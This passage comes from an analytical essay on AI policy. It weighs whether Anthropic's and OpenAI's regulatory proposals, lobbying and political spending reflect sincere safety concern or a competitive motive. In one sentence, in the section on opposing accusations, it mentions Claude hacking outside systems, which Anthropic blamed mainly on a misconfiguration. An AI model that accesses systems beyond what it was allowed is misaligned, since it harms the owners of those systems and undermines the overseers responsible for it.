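| A 14-day wait, as Anthropic will try, if it lasted throughout the period of rapid progress | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

Anthropic delayed a training run by six weeks while its other research continued. Lifland estimated that this would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, though he thought this estimate was slightly too low. All of these figures are medians of very uncertain forecasts, and Lifland favours a pause in AI research, so he has some reason to find smaller measures inadequate.

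A six-week delay to a major model could cost Anthropic a lot of revenue and still barely affect when AI becomes dangerous. It could therefore be good evidence of sincerity even if it is poor safety policy. But the company may have offset some of the loss by using the computing power for something else, so outsiders would need to know what the delay cost before giving it much weight.

The essays are more consistent with fear of a race than with any other motive. Amodei wants rules that bind all frontier developers, with evaluators inside each company to check compliance. The proposals also keep liability in place and leave room for stricter state laws, which is strong evidence that they are not a plan to avoid regulation. The essays do not rule out that a leading company wants to preserve its lead.

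### Two opposite accusations

David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, accused Anthropic in October 2025 of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Axios reported in December 2026 that he had also called Amodei's November plan regulatory capture. According to EconoTimes, he is concerned that safeguards designed for advanced systems can burden smaller companies and independent developers more.

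Much of this charge does not apply to the June framework, which exempts developers with both low revenue and low research spending. Small companies could still suffer indirectly, because many build products on models that larger developers release for anyone to download. A covered developer might stop releasing its models if it became responsible for what others did with them. Sacks would still need to show that Anthropic intended this and that it would leave the public worse off, and the framework gives little support for either claim. The October draft is better evidence of capture, but of the opposite kind, because it would have weakened regulation.

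The other accusation came in a statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, organised in November. The statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build the self-improving AI that it warns about. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. Sacks thinks Anthropic exaggerates the danger to gain power over its competitors, whereas the signatories think the danger is real and that Anthropic is adding to it.

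Calvin had made a similar case in October with a list of nine things Anthropic had done, which Mowshowitz reproduces. The list included deals for $500 billion of computing power, heavy spending on speeding up AI research, the draft bill, and a new version of the company's safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. It also included a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed Claude's hacking of outside systems mainly on a misconfiguration. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

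Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business and that the policy changes gave the company flexibility it needed, but accepted that it could have handled the letter and the draft better. He then gave his own list of expensive choices, including strict biological safeguards that lost Anthropic customers, the delayed release of its Mythos model, the conflict with the Pentagon and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agrees that they were expensive, but thinks other considerations forced some of them.

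A company that races while asking for a rule against racing is not necessarily hypocritical. In Schelling's example, hockey players went without helmets but still voted for a rule requiring them. On this view, Anthropic's computing deals show only that it will not fall behind alone, which Amodei says openly. He argues in his November essay that a company can do more to move its competitors towards safer practices if it is ahead of them. Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic's example also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence, and that a company can influence safety standards even from second place.

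The abandoned commitments are more damaging than the computing deals. A company that promised to stop development alone if safety could not keep up risked losing business, and the promise would have been hard to fake for long. By dropping it, Anthropic gave up some of its best evidence that it differed from its competitors. It may have had good reasons, since a pause by one company might achieve little, but legislators now have less evidence for judging it.

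### OpenAI's agenda and lobbying

OpenAI published its federal blueprint, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, on June 2 and its wider policy agenda the next day. In the agenda, OpenAI supports SB 53, the RAISE Act and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, as steps towards a single federal framework, an approach it calls "reverse federalism" in the blueprint. Congress would then require the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, to evaluate the most capable models, create a network of independent assessors and watch for recursive self-improvement.

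OpenAI's choice of CAISI put it at odds with the White House, which had given the job of evaluating risks to the National Security Agency, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). Mowshowitz strongly agreed with OpenAI's choice in *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint*. A civilian agency with scientific staff can publish more of its work than an intelligence agency can. OpenAI took some political risk by disagreeing with the administration.

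The main weakness of OpenAI's blueprint is enforcement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), an Institute for Security and Technology commentary that borrows the blueprint's title, points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a release, while Anthropic's framework would let the government block or reverse one. A developer could fail a test under OpenAI's plan and still release its model, although the publicity might deter it. Khan also found that the blueprint was far more specific about preemption than about how to measure risks or who would assess them.

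OpenAI also supports a broader displacement of state laws, overriding those on the same frontier risks once a "comprehensive" federal framework exists. Anthropic's framework at least specifies how strong the federal regime would have to be. OpenAI's argument for a single regime is reasonable, since fifty different sets of rules would waste money without making models safer. A later post, *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, adds that no state can fully replicate the federal government's expertise and resources for testing. But a state doesn't need to test models to require disclosure or protect employees who report dangers.

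OpenAI's proposals pose little threat to small developers. In a further post on AI policy, OpenAI argues that obligations should be proportionate to a model's abilities and risks, and that a federal law should not entrench incumbents or restrict openly released models below the frontier. It also acknowledges that the leading laboratories currently "largely set their own rules". Excluding small rivals is therefore an unlikely motive, as it was for Anthropic.

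OpenAI has acted ahead of the law in some ways. It signed early voluntary testing agreements with CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute, and says it was the first American company to sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. These steps place some burden on the company, but they also support its 2025 argument that a company that had taken them should not have to meet separate state requirements.

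OpenAI's lobbying does not always match its agenda. In April 2026, Wired reported that OpenAI supported an Illinois bill, SB 3444, that would protect developers from liability for some catastrophes if they had published safety reports and had not caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anthropic opposed the bill. OpenAI can consistently favour both disclosure and limited liability, but together they would let a developer gain protection from very expensive lawsuits by meeting an inexpensive disclosure requirement.

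OpenAI's record is consistent both with wanting one predictable set of rules and with trying to prevent stricter ones, and the two motives are hard to separate. The record does not rule out sincere concern, especially about the testing that OpenAI wants CAISI to carry out. OpenAI's support for the three state laws is weak evidence of its motives, because it had resisted SB 53 while the bill was pending. Critics were harsher on Anthropic because it had promised more, although its draft would have let a court block a model, a stronger measure than any OpenAI proposed.

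### Political spending

OpenAI and Anthropic each spent about $3 million on federal lobbying in 2025, according to their disclosures to Congress. In 2024, OpenAI spent $1.76 million and Anthropic $720,000. The disclosures list the bills and subjects that lobbyists discussed but not the changes they asked for, so readers cannot tell from them whether a company's private requests match its public positions.

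Much more money goes into elections. In February 2026 Anthropic announced a $20 million gift to Public First Action, the political group led by Brad Carson, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic said the group would oppose overriding state laws unless Congress passed stronger protections. The gift matched the position Anthropic later took in its framework. Anthropic could not recover the money if the candidates lost, but the amount was very small compared with what the company expected from its share offering. The draft bill undercut Anthropic's position eight months later.

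The largest group on the other side is Leading the Future, which wants a single national policy instead of a patchwork of state rules. It said it had raised $125 million in 2025. Its main backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Brockman and his wife, Anna, gave it $25 million that year, according to Federal Election Commission filings. The group's first announced target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

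OpenAI endorsed the RAISE Act in its June agenda, about seven months after a group funded by its president, Greg Brockman, began campaigning against the law's sponsor. Brockman and his wife gave their own money, and a company does not control what its executives do with their wealth. But legislators who hear from OpenAI also know who pays for the advertisements, and some may hesitate to sponsor a strict AI law even if OpenAI never asks them to drop it.
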